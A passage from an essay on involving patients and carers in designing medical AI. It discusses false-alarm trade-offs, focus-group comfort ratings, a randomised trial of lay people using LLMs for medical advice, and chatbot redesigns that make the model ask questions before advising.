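In the earlier example with 20 ill patients in 1,000, the lower threshold finds four more ill patients but causes 59 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra patient found. It is the better choice only for people who would accept more than about 15 needless tests to find one more ill patient.

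Clinicians and patients could answer this question differently. Nurses who deal with every alarm might accept no more than ten. Patients might accept 50 if the test is a blood sample, but only five if it is a biopsy or a day's journey to a specialist, as it was for some of the Thai patients whose eye photographs the software rejected. A carer who has to take time off work to drive someone to the appointment might give a different number. Doctors can guess what most patients would say, but they can't be sure without asking them. Neither the Geneva workshops nor the American focus groups described next asked participants this question.

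### How patients want to hear about an AI's part in a diagnosis

In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) brought 17 patients and family members together for a two-hour session in the United States. The participants discussed five scenarios in groups of two to four and rated how comfortable they would be with each, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

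| Scenario | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| An app listens to the visit and writes the notes | 4.24 | 2–5 |
| AI finds a slipped disc that the radiologist had missed, and she confirms it | 4.00 | 2–5 |
| AI prompts the doctor to offer an HIV test | 3.94 | 1–5 |
| A chatbot in the patient's online record comments on it | 3.68 | 2–5 |
| An artificial human on a video call tells the patient she has diabetes | 1.68 | 1–4 |

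In Foresman and colleagues' study, comfort scores were close together for the first four options and distinctly lower only for the artificial human, so participants mainly objected to a machine replacing the doctor who breaks the news. This is a narrower finding than the study's conclusion that comfort fell sharply as human contact decreased. One participant said of a brain tumour diagnosis, "I don't want AI telling me that." Participants were willing to use the same technology afterwards to go over things they had forgotten from the visit.

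They also wanted the doctor to have the final say, and to know if the AI had found something. Several wanted to hear about the AI before the visit, so that they had time to think. In the slipped-disc scenario, a radiologist might see no reason to mention the software, because she had checked the finding and now considered it her own. Disclosure is harder in the HIV scenario, because the software bases its suggestion partly on the patient's social history, and a doctor can avoid an awkward conversation by simply offering the test. But participants wanted to know how the tool had reached its recommendation.

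*Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, a study of decision support using generative AI, found that patients and carers wanted clear information about how a tool works, how it protects their data, whether anyone keeps monitoring it and who owns it. Of these, a clinician testing the interface is least likely to raise ownership.

A thoughtful clinician could have predicted much of this, including the worries about privacy and the wish for human oversight, both of which earlier research had found. Foresman and colleagues did not ask clinicians the same questions, so the study can't show how much the two groups differ.

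### When the patient is the user

Clinicians are least able to stand in for patients when patients use the tool themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this kind of use with 1,298 members of the public. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some had help from one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked.

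| | LLM alone | People using an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than those without one. People using an LLM scored about 60 percentage points lower than the LLM alone at naming the condition, but only about 12 points lower at choosing what to do, because the models alone already got that choice wrong in 44% of cases. Better conversation between people and models might fix most of the errors in naming the condition but far fewer of the errors in choosing what to do, which matter more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

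The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems in users' conversations with chatbots. Users often didn't know what information to give the chatbot. Slight changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers. The answers mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Tests with simulated patients had not predicted these problems.

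The three models are now old, but newer ones share at least some of the first problem. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues gave three newer models four cases that begin vaguely. In one, the patient writes that they are throwing up and that it may be food poisoning. They reveal only later that they have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which suggests a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In nine of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A patient who felt too ill to read on might have stopped at that advice.

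A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the count from nine to zero. The researchers based the instruction largely on earlier research, so developers can fix some faults without lay testers. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines at the start. The researchers tested each model once on each case, so these counts are rough.

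*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how lay users changed the design of a chatbot that Google researchers built to ask about a person's situation. In the first round of interviews, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second round the chatbot gave an answer along with its questions, which help only if people answer them, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions among the long answers, and one took them as "just questions for me to ask myself". The designers found this fault by watching people use the chatbot. They would not have found it by asking what people liked, because people said they valued the long answers.

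They then put the questions in one column and the answer in another. In a final test, 130 people tried this chatbot and an ordinary one on their own health questions. Participants found the new one more helpful and better suited to their situation, but were neutral about which they would use next time. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction but not whether anyone reached the right conclusion, so we don't know whether the redesign fixed what went wrong in Bean's trial.

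| Breakdown in Bean's trial | What lay testers could reveal | What needs a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave out important facts | Which questions people skip or misunderstand | Which facts are important |
| Small changes in wording change the answer | The many ways people describe one symptom | Which answer is right |
| Good and bad advice arrive together | Which line people remember and act on | Which advice is bad |

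### Who takes part, and when

Patients who volunteer may not be typical. Of the 17 people in the American focus groups, 11 had a postgraduate degree and 13 were women, and many came through hospital and university networks. Foresman and colleagues accept that people with less education might trust AI less or have different worries.

Whether a small group of patients is enough depends on what they are there to do. Seventeen people can't show what share of patients would refuse an AI scribe, but they can raise a problem that nobody on the team had thought of, and a survey can then measure how common it is. Recruitment can also reach a wider range of people. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* describes work in east London with people who have several long-term illnesses. Foresman's participants received a $100 gift card for two hours, and without it the group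 would probably have leaned further towards people who can give up two hours unpaid.

Another objection is that patients don't understand models well enough to help build them. *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* (Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues, 2022) suggests taking a patient advisory group through how models are built, starting with very simple ones. But training makes patients less like those who will encounter the tool, and many decisions don't require it. Patients don't need to understand neural networks to say how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept. In Geneva, a briefing on explanations barely changed the group's average demands.

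The timing of patients' involvement is harder to fix. Armstrong and Winter argue that patients have to join before a team settles the outcomes, categories and goals. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a trial of ways to explain AI to surgical patients, is an example of what usually happens instead. Three advisers with experience as patients cut technical and promotional wording and strengthened the passages on who is accountable. They had no authority over the trial's design, and its outcomes did not change. The researchers openly describe this as consultation, which at least avoids the charge of token participation.

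Patients can change more when they are involved earlier. The Tower Hamlets researchers cite a project on severe mental illness that turned towards explainable AI because of its patient contributors. They also cite a flawed algorithm for allocating kidney transplants, which a community including patients helped to rebuild. Neither example is evidence that patients fared better afterwards.

### Testing whether clinicians can stand in

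A hospital could check at low cost whether its clinicians can speak for its patients. It would list the undecided design choices for one tool, such as how many needless tests to accept, when to mention the AI and what a chatbot should ask first. Patients, carers and clinicians would answer separately, and the clinicians would also predict the patients' answers. Where the predictions were close, the hospital could reasonably rely on its clinicians. It would need to compare the spread of answers as well as the averages. Comfort with the HIV prompt, for example, ranged from 1 to 5, so an accurate guess at the average would miss the people who found the prompt intolerable.

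Carers' warnings need a different test. Nurses could ask a relative at set times whether the patient seems worse than the day before, record the answer, and respond to it as they usually would. Researchers would then build the same risk model with and without those answers and compare the two on new patients. If the answers add nothing to the pulse, temperature and blood results, the records already contain what the family noticed. If they add a lot, leaving carers out makes the model less accurate. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, since worried relatives can be wrong.

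Finding out whether involving patients improves the finished tool would take a trial of design methods, like the one proposed earlier for chatbots, but with some teams working with clinicians alone and others with clinicians, patients and carers. If it used outcomes like Bean's, it could be much smaller than the missed-diagnosis trial, which needed 6,900 people. To detect a rise from 44% to 54% in the share of people who choose the right course of action, it would need about 400 people per method, by the same rule of thumb and before allowing for differences between teams. But Bean's participants were given the whole case in writing, so a chatbot that did best in such a trial would still need testing with people who are ill and must work out for themselves which symptoms to mention.
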